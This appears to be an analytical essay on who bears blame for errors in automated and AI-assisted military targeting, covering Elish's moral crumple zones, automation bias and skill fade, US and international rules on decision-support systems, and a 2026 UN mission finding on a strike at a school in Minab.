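Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

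Her cases include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

A later road accident fits her idea closely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate way to deal with their complacency about the automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

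In one military example, the Patriot battalion's tactical director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the system fired. An Army board recommended a reprimand for him, although other people had chosen the training standard and the automatic mode.

American commanders, however, do not usually make a scapegoat of the person who approved a strike. The Pentagon punished nobody for the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and no reviewer is publicly known to have been punished over Minab. In such cases the blame seems to be shared so widely that no one bears much of it, which protects the organisation at least as well as a scapegoat would.

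The idea can also excuse too much. The Uber driver looked at her phone, and the officer left a picture unopened when she had time to look at it. A fair test is what the person could have done with the time, information and authority they had. An officer who had only 40 seconds deserves little blame under that test, though one might still ask why she never told anyone that the job was impossible.

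### When the institution let the skill fade

Suppose the officer did open the newer picture and studied it for ten minutes. Years ago she would have recognised the washing lines as a sign of families, but after five years of confirming labels she sees only a cluttered yard.

People often blame someone who could not have done better at the time, if the inability was their own fault. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to an earlier choice. In the officer's case, most of the blame traces back to her superiors, who chose the software, told her to use it on every shift and gave her no time to practise. Blaming her for missing the washing lines would be like blaming a soldier for shooting badly after his army stopped giving him ammunition to train with.

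An operator would deserve some blame if she knew she was out of practice and said nothing, just as a surgeon would for agreeing to an operation he hadn't performed in years. But people who are out of practice may not know it, and Gillen's pilots didn't. A recruit who never learned the skill can't be expected to notice that she lacks it.

The blame then belongs to the people who could have maintained her skill. Her unit's commander could have scheduled practice, and the training command could have tested her with the software off. They may answer that nobody had shown that analysts lose skill this way. That defence is partly fair, because the evidence is thin. But it gets weaker each year they decline to run a cheap test, because people have warned about the risk since Bainbridge's paper in 1983.

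Responsibility may also be hard to trace, because the officer who cut the practice hours may have moved to another post long before the strike, and each of his successors could say that he had inherited the arrangement. An army could prevent this by requiring a named officer to certify, say once a year, that the reviewers can do their work without the software. That officer could then be questioned about a false or careless certificate. Certifying the moral judgement that Vallor thinks may fade would be much harder, because there is no agreed test for it.

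### What states have accepted

States have agreed on much less about decision support than about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training in a system's limits and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

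The directive applies to weapon systems. A weapon that finds and ranks possible targets itself still counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only those an operator has selected, so the directive covers target-finding software inside a weapon. Maven produces lists and proposes other units' weapons, so it seems to fall outside the directive, like other software that only makes recommendations.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader. The United States promoted it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The State Department's description of it explicitly includes decision-support systems. Under one clause, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This clause addresses the officer's mistake more directly than any other text discussed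 here.

However, the declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspections or penalties. It also relies on training, which helped only modestly in Skitka's experiment. A state could comply by giving its officers a lecture on automation bias, even if it then asked each of them to clear 300 targets in a night.

The UN talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before a review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference then gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The International Committee of the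 Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these talks as covering weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A system whose recommendations need a person's approval therefore seems to fall outside the talks.

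| | Legally binding | Covers decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Yes, for states that joined | Yes, because it covers any attack |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No, it is an internal Pentagon policy | Only inside a weapon system |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Apparently not |

If an officer approves every name after a 20-second check for something irrelevant, the system hardly differs from a weapon that picks its own targets. Yet her approval could exempt the system from a future treaty on such weapons, so a state could avoid the rules by adding a person to approve each target. Negotiators could close this loophole by defining what counts as human intervention, for example by requiring that the person has enough time and information to refuse.

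Additional Protocol I also requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful before they use it. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". If it is, the review would be an obvious time to test how often operators follow the software's mistaken recommendations.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at the school in Minab. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The mission consists of three independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. For the whole report, which also covers crimes against humanity by the Iranian authorities, they interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and videos, according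 to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*.

The mission first had to establish who fired. According to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, its evidence was that only the United States had Tomahawk missiles in this war and that press reports of the preliminary American inquiry also pointed to the United States. The mission concluded that the building was the intended target, citing survivors who said that the school was hit twice.

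On verification, the mission pointed to the outdated database entry and to signs of a school that anyone could have found before the strike. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's conclusion that the US had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" the target, which is the language of Article 57. The conclusion would be the same whether Maven or a planner had put the school on the list, because the duty to verify doesn't depend on where a target came from.

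This part of the finding seems well supported by the public evidence.

The mission held that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely*, the mission cited as evidence public statements by the president and the defence secretary, which it believed showed that protecting civilians had become a lower priority.

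Such statements are only indirect evidence of what the people who approved this target knew. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings they described about old records would be much stronger evidence, because commanders who set them aside knew that some targets might be wrong. The mission could also assess what "the United States" knew by combining the knowledge of the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 with that of the commanders who approved the strike in 2026. A court trying an individual could convict only if that person knew enough, and the officers who trusted the Revolutionary Guard label may have had no doubts.

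Some press accounts claim more than the mission found. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports a finding of intent to strike a civilian target, but the passages it quotes support only intent to hit that building and recklessness about what it was.

The mission called the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack", which is an odd description because the missiles were precise and hit the building they were aimed at. Additional Protocol I's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes those not directed at a specific military objective. A force that never establishes what a building is has arguably not directed its attack at a military objective. But the strike could also be seen as a mistaken attack on a particular building, which is a different wrong and, for the ICC, requires intent.

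Lawyers who do not support the war have criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), published in Opinio Juris, is by a writer who calls the attack on Iran a crime of aggression and has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in it. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

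Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission urged the United States to compensate the victims fully and prevent more such strikes. The mission cannot enforce this or open a criminal case. National courts and the ICC could use its findings, but the United States is not a member of the ICC, and the court would probably have no jurisdiction over the strike unless Iran accepted it.

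The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information, and it rejected the report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. According to Gulf News, the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, having withdrawn from the Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report.

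None of these replies addressed whether anyone had verified the target. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school. He may be right, but the mission's finding is about recklessness, which does not require purpose.
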